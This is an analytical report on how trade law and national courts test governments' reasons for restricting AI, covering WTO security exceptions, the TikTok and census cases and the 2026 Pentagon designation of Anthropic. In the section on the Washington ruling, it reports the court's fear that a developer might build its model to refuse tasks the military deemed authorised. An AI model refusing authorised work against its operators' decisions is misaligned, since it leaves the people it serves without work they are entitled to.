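| Rule | As described | Compute falls to 8 × 10²⁴ | Compute rises to 2 × 10²⁶ | Parameters rise to 2.1 trillion | Revenue rises to $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for systemic risk | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State duties to report incidents and publish basic information | No | No | **Yes** | No | No |
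| State duties to write a safety framework | No | No | No | No | No |
| Chinese export licence | No | No | **Yes, automatic** | **Yes, automatic** | No |
| EU gatekeeper duties | No | No | No | No | No |

Revenue matters when compute also rises, but the table doesn't show this because it changes one figure at a time. If compute rises to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue to $600 million, the company becomes a large developer in all three states and must write a safety framework. If the company used another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to fine-tune the original model, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, and its first state duties would begin without a new model.

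The parameter count matters only in China, and there it has little effect while the weights are open, because the licence is automatic. If the company kept the weights private, it would need a full review before installing a 2.1-trillion-parameter model on a foreign bank's computers. The original model could also need a licence if a better model left the ranking and the original moved into the top ten.

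The American chip rule of November 2026 matters only if the company trains quickly on chips it rents abroad. At 16 bits per number, the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP is about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 770 days. To finish in 90 days, even at full theoretical speed, the company would need to rent about 103 million TPP, more than eight times the threshold. The data centre would then need a licence to get its chips, although the finished model would be the same.

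If the company moved its headquarters from Shanghai to Toulouse and trained the model there, the Chinese licence and the limit on rented computing power would no longer apply, but its EU safety duties would stay the same.

None of these figures would affect measures like those against DeepSeek. If the company ran a chatbot that stored Italians' conversations in China without proper safeguards, the Garante could stop it even if training the model had taken a thousandth of the compute. A hospital in Milan that ran the published weights on its own server would send the company no data, so an order like Italy's would not affect it. A US federal agency that ran the weights on its own server would have to remove the model if Homeland Security named the company in an order like the one on DeepSeek.

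## How trade law treats each reason

A government that restricts foreign AI may have to defend the restriction at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members have promised not to discriminate against each other's trade. If a panel of experts finds that the restriction breaks a trade rule, the government can still win by showing that an exception applies. Each exception covers only certain aims, so the reason a government gives largely determines what it has to prove.

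### The rules on goods and services

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, including chips and robots. Article I requires a member to treat trade with every other member as well as it treats trade with any other country. Article III requires it to treat imports no worse than its own products. Article XI forbids most bans and restrictive licences on imports and exports. Requiring a licence to export chips to China but not to Japan therefore appears to break Articles I and XI.

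The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) has weaker rules. A member must treat all foreign countries alike in almost every service, but it has to open its market and treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own only in sectors where it has made a commitment. Shang and Du, in *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, conclude that bans and sanctions on foreign AI appear to break several of these rules, so the outcome of a dispute would depend on whether an exception applies.

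A chatbot that runs on foreign servers is a service, so a country that has made no commitment on such services could shut out every foreign chatbot. It would break the rule on equal treatment, however, if it shut out only Chinese ones. The American order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models probably broke none of the main GATS rules, because those rules protect foreign suppliers and the order restrained an American one. WTO members have never settled whether software that a customer downloads is a good or a service, so it is unclear which rules cover the sale of a model's weights.

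The main GATS rules do not apply to services that a government buys for its own use, so the bans on DeepSeek that cover only official devices are hard to challenge.

### Product rules

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers compulsory requirements for goods and the checks that goods must pass, but not services. It clearly applies to the EU's AI Act where AI is part of a product, such as a medical scanner, but less clearly where a company offers a chatbot online. The EU still notified the draft Act under this agreement.

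Under Article 2.2 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a technical rule must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective, taking into account the risks of not achieving it. Legitimate objectives include health, safety, the environment and national security. The complaining country has to show that a less restrictive rule would work as well. This helps a safety regulator, because a government that relies on an exception to trade rules has to prove that the exception applies.

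A rule that follows an international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A government that writes its own test for AI robustness when a suitable international standard exists loses that presumption and may have to explain why the standard would not work. Members must also publish draft rules and consider comments, but can skip this step when an urgent problem of safety, health, the environment or national security arises.

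A technical rule justified by national security faces no lighter test under Article 2.2 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade than a rule with another aim. If a country cited security to ban street cameras that contain Chinese AI chips, a panel could ask whether a security inspection of all cameras would protect the country equally well. No panel has settled whether a country whose rule failed this test could rely on the GATT's security exception.

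### The general exceptions

Article XX of the GATT and Article XIV of the GATS let members restrict trade for listed aims. Both lists include public morals, human health and compliance with laws that are consistent with trade rules. The GATS also lists public order and mentions laws on safety and the privacy of personal data. Neither list includes keeping a lead over a foreign rival.

For most aims relevant to AI, the government must show that its measure is necessary. A panel weighs the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how much the measure restricts trade. The complaining country can then propose less restrictive alternatives. The government may choose how much protection it wants, so it can reject an alternative that would protect people less, but not one that is merely inconvenient.

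The article's opening paragraph, which lawyers call the chapeau, also bars the government from applying the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily between countries or disguises a restriction on trade.

The United States failed at this last stage when Antigua and Barbuda challenged its laws on online betting. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals. But the United States lost on the chapeau because it had not shown that its ban applied equally to American companies that took online bets on horse races. A government that banned foreign AI companions for harming children would have the same problem if it did not restrict similar domestic apps.

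The United States also relied on public morals to defend tariffs it had imposed on Chinese goods over alleged theft of American technology. A WTO panel (2020) found that the United States had not adequately explained how tariffs on the products it had chosen would protect public morals.

### The security exception

Under Article XXI(b) of the GATT, a member may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms or in other goods that supply a military, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Article XIV *bis* of the GATS is almost the same. Neither clause has a chapeau barring arbitrary discrimination or mentions alternatives.

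No panel interpreted the clause until the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). Russia had stopped Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan from crossing the Russia–Ukraine border. Trucks and trains had to go through Belarus, and some goods could not cross Russia at all. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review a security measure, and the United States, a third party in the case, argued that panels could not rule on such claims.

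The panel disagreed, reasoning that the three situations would not limit anything if each government could decide for itself whether they existed. It divided the questions as follows.

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Is there a war or other emergency, and did the government act during it? | The panel, on the evidence |
| What are the country's essential security interests? | The government, in good faith, and it must describe them |
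| Could the measure plausibly protect those interests? | The panel, which asks only for a minimum of plausibility |
| Is the measure necessary? | The government |

The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a country. Ordinary political and economic disputes do not count. The further a situation is from war, the more precisely the government must explain its security interests, and it may not relabel trade interests as security interests.

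Russia won, although it described the emergency mainly through a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country. The panel called Russia's account of its interests "minimally satisfactory" and accepted it because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict. The panel did not examine whether Russia could have protected its border while restricting trade less.

A government can still fail the plausibility test. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) includes a 2020 ruling on Saudi Arabia, which had cut relations with Qatar. The panel accepted that there was an emergency and that Saudi Arabia could have security reasons for stopping a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. It rejected the security defence for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate service that copied the broadcaster's programmes. By the same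 logic, a conflict with another country might justify banning that country's chatbot, but it would hardly justify letting local companies copy the software.

### The American defeats of 2022

In 2018 the United States put tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, citing national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye complained. The United States pointed to a worldwide surplus of steelmaking capacity, which the G7 and other governments had called a serious problem.

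The panel on China's complaint (WTO, 2022) did not find that the surplus amounted to an emergency in international relations, because an emergency had to be comparable to war in its effect on relations between countries. The security defence failed on that first question, so the panel never had to decide whether the tariffs protected American security. The tariffs exceeded the maximum rates the United States had agreed to, and the exemptions gave countries such as Australia and South Korea an unfair advantage.

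Twelve days later another panel ruled on a requirement that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China", which the United States had adopted after Beijing tightened its control of the city. The South China Morning Post reported that the panel accepted that many governments were highly concerned about human rights there, but not that the situation had reached the "requisite gravity". The panel also confirmed that panels may review whether the three situations exist (WTO, 2022).

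The United States rejected the steel rulings. A spokesman for its trade representative said that the WTO had "no authority to second-guess" a member's response to security threats, according to Third World Network. The United States kept the tariffs and raised them to 50 per cent in 2025.

These rulings are hard to apply to AI. US-China relations clearly involve heightened tension, the phrase the *Russia* panel used. But the Hong Kong panel looked for a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations. The two countries still trade heavily, and their presidents discussed AI in November 2026. *If I Were an Appellate Body* (2023), a post on an international trade law blog, argues that the 2022 reports severely limit the exception at a time when governments no longer see security only in extreme situations. Even a serious danger is hard to call an "emergency" if it grows over years as models improve.

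### One ban under each reason

Suppose a country has committed to open its market to chatbot services but bans a chatbot from one foreign country while allowing chatbots from everywhere else. The ban breaks its market access commitment and the GATS rule on equal treatment of foreign countries, so the government needs an exception.

| Reason | Exception | What the government must prove | Likely weakness |
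|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Human health, or compliance with safety laws | The chatbot is dangerous, milder measures would not work, and chatbots with the same fault get the same treatment | The company could fix the fault |
| National security | Security exception | There is a war or emergency, or the service supplies a military, and the ban could plausibly protect the country | There is no emergency |
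| Competition law | Compliance with competition law | The law is consistent with trade rules, and the ban is necessary to enforce it | A fine or an order to change conduct would be enough |
| Economic rivalry | None | – | The ban fails |
| Human rights | Compliance with privacy laws, or public morals | The ban is necessary to protect users' rights, and other companies face the same rules | The company could store the data elsewhere |

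A safety regulator worried about weapons instead of users' health might invoke the GATS public order exception, which applies only to a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Help with making a biological weapon would surely count, but the government would need evidence that the restricted chatbot gave such help and that the permitted chatbots did not.

Italy's order would be one of the easier measures against DeepSeek to defend, because the company could correct the breaches and the regulator had treated ChatGPT in much the same way. A privacy ban that allowed no correction would be harder to justify, since a panel would ask why the government had not first demanded safer storage.

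A government might instead object to how the chatbot's maker treats people in the maker's own country, for example by helping the police to track a minority. Privacy law would not help much to justify a ban on this ground, because the ban would not protect the chatbot's users, but the public morals exception might. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that Europeans' moral concern about seal hunting, including hunts abroad, could justify an import ban. The EU still lost on the chapeau because its exemption for hunts by Indigenous communities favoured Greenland. The seal ruling gives a government a reasonable argument for banning software because of how its maker treats people, but the government would have to apply the ban to companies from friendly countries that did the same.

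### Why governments reach for security

A government that restricts a chatbot on security grounds has a much easier case, once it shows there is an emergency, than one that relies on privacy or safety. It does not have to prove that the chatbot harmed anyone or consider whether the company could fix the problem, and it may exempt its allies. Officials therefore have a reason to cite security even when they are mainly worried about something else. The lighter test also leaves a less informative public record, because a regulator that has to consider alternatives usually writes down what is wrong with the product.

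The advantage depends on where the country is. Taiwan could point to China's military pressure to defend a ban on a publicly available Chinese chatbot. Denmark would find it harder to show an emergency in its relations with China, and would do better to rely on data protection if its regulator had found breaches. After the 2022 rulings, a government that cites only security, without an emergency, may have no defence.

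The United States maintains that security claims are beyond review, which would remove even that risk. A government that honestly gave privacy as its reason would then face a test that a less candid government could avoid by claiming security.

*The National Security Exception at the WTO* (Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis, 2024) traces this problem to how panels apply the exception. Panels ask when a government may act but hardly examine how, although the same action can serve security or protect domestic companies. For example, a country might want to make some of its own semiconductors to avoid depending entirely on imports. If it only wants more domestic production, a subsidy achieves this without raising prices for buyers. A tariff works better for reducing reliance on imports, because it also discourages people from buying foreign chips. In the paper's simple model, a subsidy would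 have to be twice as large as a tariff to reduce imports by the same amount. Restricting trade with an enemy makes most sense if the aim is to reduce the enemy's income.

If a panel required governments to name the exact aim of a restriction, it could notice when the restriction didn't suit that aim. For example, it could ask why a ban on DeepSeek meant to prevent spying also covered locally run models. This would make the security test stricter while still letting governments decide how much security they want.

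### China's complaint over American chip controls

China requested consultations with the United States, the compulsory first stage of a WTO dispute, on 12 December 2022, two months after the first broad chip controls. The US trade representative's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the claims. China invoked GATT Articles I and XI, and Article X, which requires members to publish trade rules and apply them consistently. It also cited agreements on investment, patents and services.

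In reply, a spokesman for the US Trade Representative told Reuters that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security issues, according to PC Gamer's *China petitions WTO as more countries promise semiconductor sanctions*. When Taiwan asked to join the consultations because of its chip industry, the United States repeated its position that the WTO cannot review or resolve security matters, in a letter published by USTR (2023).

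In January 2026 the trade representative's office still listed the case as pending, with no panel. China could have asked for one after 60 days of unsuccessful talks, and the United States could not have blocked a second request. China may have held back because it could not enforce a victory and because a strict reading of the exception could be used against its own mineral controls.

If a panel heard the case, China would have a strong claim that the licences break Articles I and XI. The United States could argue that US–Chinese tension is an emergency, since military rivalry is closer to war than the steel surplus it cited in the steel cases. *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232 Tariffs* (2022) raised the possibility that those cases would have gone differently if the United States had named another emergency.

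The United States could also rely on the clause about supplying a military, which no panel had interpreted when Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues wrote. The clause covers goods traded "directly or indirectly" for that purpose. Advanced chips can help design weapons, and Chinese policy encourages companies and the army to share technology. But the *Russia* panel noted that "relating to" requires a close and genuine link between a measure and its aim. That link is easier to show for a chip sold to a military laboratory than for one used by a shopping website.

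The 25 per cent fee on H200 sales has since weakened both arguments, although the controls on Nvidia's most advanced chips would probably still meet the low plausibility standard.

### What losing means without an Appellate Body

When a panel rules against a government, WTO members adopt the report almost automatically unless someone appeals, which stops adoption until the Appellate Body has ruled. Once the report is adopted, the losing government has to change its measure. If it doesn't, the winner can get permission to retaliate, for example with tariffs of equivalent value.

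The United States has blocked new appointments to the WTO Appellate Body for years, and the body has had too few members to hear new appeals since December 2019. In May, the EU (2026) complained that the WTO no longer guarantees binding resolution of trade disputes. By the autumn of 2026, the United States had blocked the selection of members for the hundredth time (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

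A government that loses can therefore appeal to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case. Lawyers call this appealing "into the void". The United States did this with the steel and Hong Kong rulings in January 2023. It did so again in February 2026 with a ruling on tax credits under its Inflation Reduction Act, the same day it blocked a proposal by 130 countries to fill the vacancies, according to Kanth (2026), *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*.

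The EU, China, Japan and several dozen other WTO members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration. If China successfully challenged an EU restriction on Chinese AI, the EU could not block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer functions. European drafters therefore have to take the legal tests more seriously than American drafters do.

Countries still bring cases against the United States. On 24 November 2026 members considered Brazil's request for a panel on American duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). A favourable report gives a government a public finding it can use in negotiations or to justify its own response. The 2022 blog post on the steel tariffs expressed doubt that Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye would take countermeasures based on a panel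 report alone, and smaller countries have good reason to avoid a trade fight with the United States.

### Whether panels should review security claims

The United States bases its argument for deference partly on grammar. In the steel cases, the USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* argued that "taken in time of" describes the action a government takes, so the clause as a whole gives each member the right to act as it considers necessary during an emergency. The *Russia* panel admitted that the words alone could support such a reading, but rejected it because the list of situations would then have no purpose.

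The practical argument for deference is better. Governments act on intelligence they cannot show to trade experts, and Article XXI(a) lets them withhold information whose disclosure would harm their security. An agency that has learned of a foreign army's plans for an AI model may be unable to prove the danger without revealing its source. Alexander (2023) describes the American view that national security is a sensitive matter on which the WTO should defer to the member concerned. Judges do not bear the consequences of getting such a question wrong. A government that believes its citizens are in danger will ignore an adverse ruling anyway, which damages the WTO's authority over ordinary disputes.

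The main argument for review is that a government could otherwise cancel any trade promise by citing security. Ukraine objected that the defending government would then decide the outcome of its own case. The steel tariffs show that this danger is real, since the United States applied them to close allies and exempted some countries. In the *Russia* case, China, now the main target of American controls, accepted that panels had jurisdiction but urged them to use "extreme caution" and leave room for governments' own judgment.

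The *Russia* ruling answers much of the practical objection. The panel relied on public facts to establish the emergency and left the choice of measure to the government, so Russia did not have to disclose any secrets. This approach works less well for AI threats that only intelligence agencies can see. In those cases, a panel must either accept a claim it cannot check or reject one that may be true.

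Lester and Zhu proposed a way around this choice, called "rebalancing", in a 2019 article that Shang and Du cite. A government could restrict trade for security reasons without proving them, but the countries it harmed could withdraw trade benefits of similar value. A government with a genuine fear would probably accept that loss, while one that mainly wanted to protect its own AI companies would gain much less from calling the restriction a security measure. The proposal is weaker against large economies, which can bear the loss more easily than small ones. Malaysia, for example, could withdraw benefits from American exporters, but it would still need American chips.

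## How national courts test a stated reason

Only governments can bring cases at the WTO, so a company or a user who wants to challenge an AI restriction has to go to a national court. Judges there can ask whether the law gives officials the power they used, whether evidence supports the reason they gave, and whether that reason is the real one. Courts usually avoid the last question because answering it may mean calling a minister insincere.

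Most court challenges to US federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The act lets a court cancel a decision that exceeds the agency's powers or is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The judge normally looks only at the documents the agency had when it decided.

### The pretext rule

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US commerce secretary, decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. New York and other states sued because they expected immigrant households not to respond, which could cost the states federal money and seats in Congress.

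In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had the power to add a citizenship question to the census and that the evidence before him could support his choice. It still ruled against him, five to four. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since his first days in office and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Justice Department did so only after Ross contacted the attorney general. Chief Justice John Roberts concluded that Ross's stated reason, enforcing the Voting Rights Act, "seems to have been contrived".

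An official may have unstated motives or start with a preference, but the stated reason must be genuine. A court can send a decision back when the record clearly doesn't match the explanation, and the agency can then try again with its real reason. Ross ran out of time to do so because the government had to print the census forms, and the administration dropped the question within weeks.

The Administrative Procedure Act does not cover decisions by Congress or the president, and the part that supports the pretext rule does not apply to export controls. Someone who suspects that a chip export control serves commercial ends therefore cannot easily use the pretext rule to challenge it. They would have to argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

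### TikTok v. Garland

In April 2024 Congress barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it by 19 January 2025. The government gave two security reasons: that China could obtain data on TikTok's 170 million American users, and that it could secretly influence what the app showed them. TikTok argued that the law violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

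The two reasons would normally face different tests. The fear of Chinese influence concerned what people saw, and courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must then show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work. The fear about data did not concern content, so it would face intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a law that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

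The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent on 17 January 2025, based on the concern about data collection. It assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech, and applied intermediate scrutiny. It concluded that Congress would have passed the law because of data collection alone, so it did not rule on whether the fear of influence was a valid reason.

The level of scrutiny mattered most for TikTok's proposed alternatives, such as limits on sharing data. Under strict scrutiny, the government would have had to show that these alternatives would fail, but under intermediate scrutiny Congress could reject them without that showing. TikTok also pointed out that the law treated it differently from other Chinese-owned apps that collect data. The Court answered that Congress may deal with one part of a problem at a time.

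The appeals court in Washington had upheld the law under strict scrutiny a month earlier, accepting both reasons, so TikTok might have lost either way. But the Supreme Court ruled more narrowly and left the second reason unsettled. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this, writing that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion".

Congress could probably use the same defense for a ban on a chatbot that stores Americans' conversations in China. Banning a chatbot because it repeats Chinese propaganda would be much harder to defend. Giving more than one reason also helps the government. Ross lost because he had given only one reason and the Court did not believe it, whereas Congress had given two and needed only one to survive.

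### The designation of Anthropic

The US Department of War had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and the company refused on 26 February.

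On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. He signed the formal designations on 3 March.

He used two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief. A 2010 law covers the department's national security systems, and Anthropic challenged the designation under it in a federal trial court in California. The other law is the 2018 act on federal supply chains, which Homeland Security later used against DeepSeek. Challenges under that act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

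#### The California ruling

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). The government's reason came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed, without contradiction, that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models.

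The remaining reason was distrust, which the memo tied to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She ruled that the 2010 law concerns adversaries who covertly sabotage systems and does not cover an open argument over contract terms.

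Lin also applied the pretext rule. Michael wrote his memo after Hegseth had announced the result. The day after the formal designation, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. Lin left the department free to buy its AI elsewhere, and rejected a separate claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers.

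#### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the designation followed from the company's refusal of contract terms (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

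The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. The 2010 law requires a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law refers to a risk that "any person" will manipulate a product, and "any person" can include a supplier with principled objections.

The majority is reasonably concerned that a company strongly opposed to a use might train its next model to refuse it, and Lin's finding covers only installed models. But the department tests each new version and decides when to install it. It could have ended the contract, and Anthropic had offered to help it move to another supplier. The appeals court also gave weight to the circumstances in April, when it refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court set the financial harm to one company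 against judges managing military purchases "during an active military conflict".

Both rulings are in effect for now. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The remaining restriction is therefore close to what a fear about military systems would justify.

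On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case when he wrote on 20 November.

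Courts are more willing to enforce fair process than to question motives. Lin cites another 2026 D.C. Circuit ruling, on the Chinese sensor maker Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The court ruled that the Pentagon had to disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company reply before listing it, but left the listing in place while the Pentagon corrected the mistake.

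### Lawsuits against the June 2026 order

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued on 23 June 2026, eleven days after Commerce restricted the model. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), its main argument was that the order went beyond what the export control and emergency powers laws allow. Legion also argued that a model's answers are protected "informational materials".

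Commerce lifted the order a week later, and there is no report of a ruling on whether it was lawful. American courts decide only live disputes, and the order Legion had asked the court to cancel no longer existed. An exception applies when a defendant stops voluntarily and might start again. Lin relied on it in the Anthropic case because officials were still defending what they had done. Legion could make the same argument about Commerce, which withdrew the letter without giving up the power it had claimed.

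An emergency order can thus shut down a product worldwide for 18 days and end before a judge examines the reason for it.

### Model weights as speech

If a model's weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them restrains speech in advance, which American courts rarely allow. The best precedents concern encryption. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in favour of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed an export licence to publish encryption code. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules in the meantime. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

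Weights fit this reasoning less well because people don't read them to learn what their author thinks, but researchers do publish them so that others can study and change them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question open but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court has required such protections for film censorship since 1965, including a short deadline and a prompt court decision. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

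*TikTok v. Garland* suggests that what triggers a restriction on AI might matter as much as the reason given in its preamble. If a rule required a licence for models that can break into computer networks, the government could ask for intermediate scrutiny because the rule concerns what the software does. If the rule applied to models that express certain political views, it would almost certainly face strict scrutiny.

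### Proportionality in EU law

European judges have less need to decide whether a government is sincere, because EU law lets them test whether a measure goes further than its stated reason requires. In *La Quadrature du Net*, decided in October 2020, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on French and Belgian laws that made phone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications, including whom people contacted and from where. The Court held that EU law applied despite the governments' security claims, because the laws imposed duties on companies.

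The court accepted that national security can justify more intrusion than fighting crime can. But a government may order companies to keep everyone's records only while it faces a serious threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable", and only for as long as strictly necessary. A court or an independent body must be able to review the order and make a binding decision.

France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, applied the ruling in April 2021. It found the threat serious enough to let the storage continue for national security and told the government to reassess the threat regularly. The court deferred to the government on whether a danger existed about as much as the D.C. Circuit did, but the French government has to keep showing that the danger exists.

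### Signs that the stated reason is not the real one

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, and a stated reason becomes doubtful when several occur together.

- *The decision came first.* Ross wanted his census question months before the Justice Department requested it. Hegseth announced his decision about Anthropic on a Friday, and Michael's memo is dated the following Monday. In an earlier immigration case, the Supreme Court accepted a decision that officials had reconsidered for six weeks, even though they had favoured the result from the start.
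- *Officials act as if the danger were small.* Three days before he announced the designation, Hegseth threatened to use a different law to compel Anthropic to supply Claude as essential to national security. Trump suspended enforcement of the TikTok law on his first day in office and kept extending the delay until ByteDance gave up control of the American business in January 2026. He could say that he was giving buyers time, but China could have collected data throughout.
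- *The reason changes under questioning.* On 17 March Michael told the California court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he mentioned only the risk from updates.
- *The measure covers people who pose no danger.* Hegseth's order would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts, and the government conceded that no statute allowed this.
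- *Nobody seriously considered a milder measure.* Hegseth's letters to Congress stated that no less intrusive measure was available but did not discuss any. In the census case, the Justice Department refused to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data.
- *The measure has no end date.* Hegseth called his decision about Anthropic final, although the dispute was over two contract terms that either side could have changed. Under *La Quadrature du Net*, a government that orders mass storage of data has to limit the order in time and justify each renewal.

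## Security framing and cooperation: theory and past cases

A government's security reason for restricting AI can be genuine and survive court review, yet still make it harder for other governments to cooperate. This matters most for catastrophic risks, such as an AI system that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, because an outbreak can spread from one country to the rest. Scholars disagree about whether calling such a danger a matter of national security makes rival governments more or less likely to reach agreements on it.

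### How an issue becomes a security matter

According to securitization theory, an issue becomes a security matter when people accept it as one, whether or not the danger is real. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard version in 1998. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, describe its parts:

- *The speaker* has enough authority to declare a threat, as a president or a defence ministry does.
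- *The referent object* is what the speaker wants to protect, traditionally the nation.
- *The existential threat* is a danger to its survival.
- *The audience* accepts or rejects the speaker's claim. It may be a parliament, the voters or allied governments.
- *The exceptional measures* go beyond normal politics. Examples are secrecy and skipping the usual procedures.

The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models fits most of this description, but the Commerce Department sent its letter privately and did not try to persuade an audience first. Floyd argues in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures* that securitization succeeds when someone declares a threat, the responsible people act, and they justify the action by that threat. It requires neither an approving audience nor an existential threat. This version suits AI restrictions better, because officials can impose export controls without asking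 a parliament.

The thing a security claim seeks to protect, its "referent object", can be larger than a nation. Buzan and Wæver call security claims on that scale "macrosecuritization", and the widest concern humanity as a whole. They argue that claims about humanity are harder to sustain, because humanity lacks the kind of rival that a nation usually defines itself against.

Officials can also describe the same danger as either a threat or a risk. Threat language points to an enemy, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures. Risk language concerns conditions that might cause harm later and supports precautions such as testing, safety margins and regulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify four well-known texts as follows.

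| | Threat language | Risk language |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to the nation | The 2019 report of the National Security Commission on AI, which treats China as a hostile rival | President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which made developers of the largest models report on their training and tests |
| Danger to humanity | The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war | Statements by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings, which call for research and international governance |

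The classification takes some judgement. Another reader might have put the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement under risk, because it names no enemy and proposes no particular measure.

Claiming to act for humanity also has dangers. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask who gets to define humanity and its interests. They fear that a few powerful governments could present their own interests as everyone's, and that emergency powers could expand from national to global scale. If the United States justified its chip licensing as protection for humanity, China would have as much reason to object as it does now.

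### Sears's explanation of failure

In *Existential Security*, the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears (2020) proposed that governments adopt a new kind of security policy to protect humankind from human-made dangers that could destroy civilisation. In his doctoral dissertation, which he finished shortly before his death in 2023, he asked why governments so often fail to act on such dangers.

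He answers that leaders hear two competing accounts. In one, the danger threatens everyone, so governments should restrain themselves together; in the other, the danger is that a rival will gain an advantage, so the nation should get ahead. Because no world authority can act for humanity, the decision falls to the great powers. When the national account prevails, they fear each other more than they fear the danger, and may build more of the dangerous technology.

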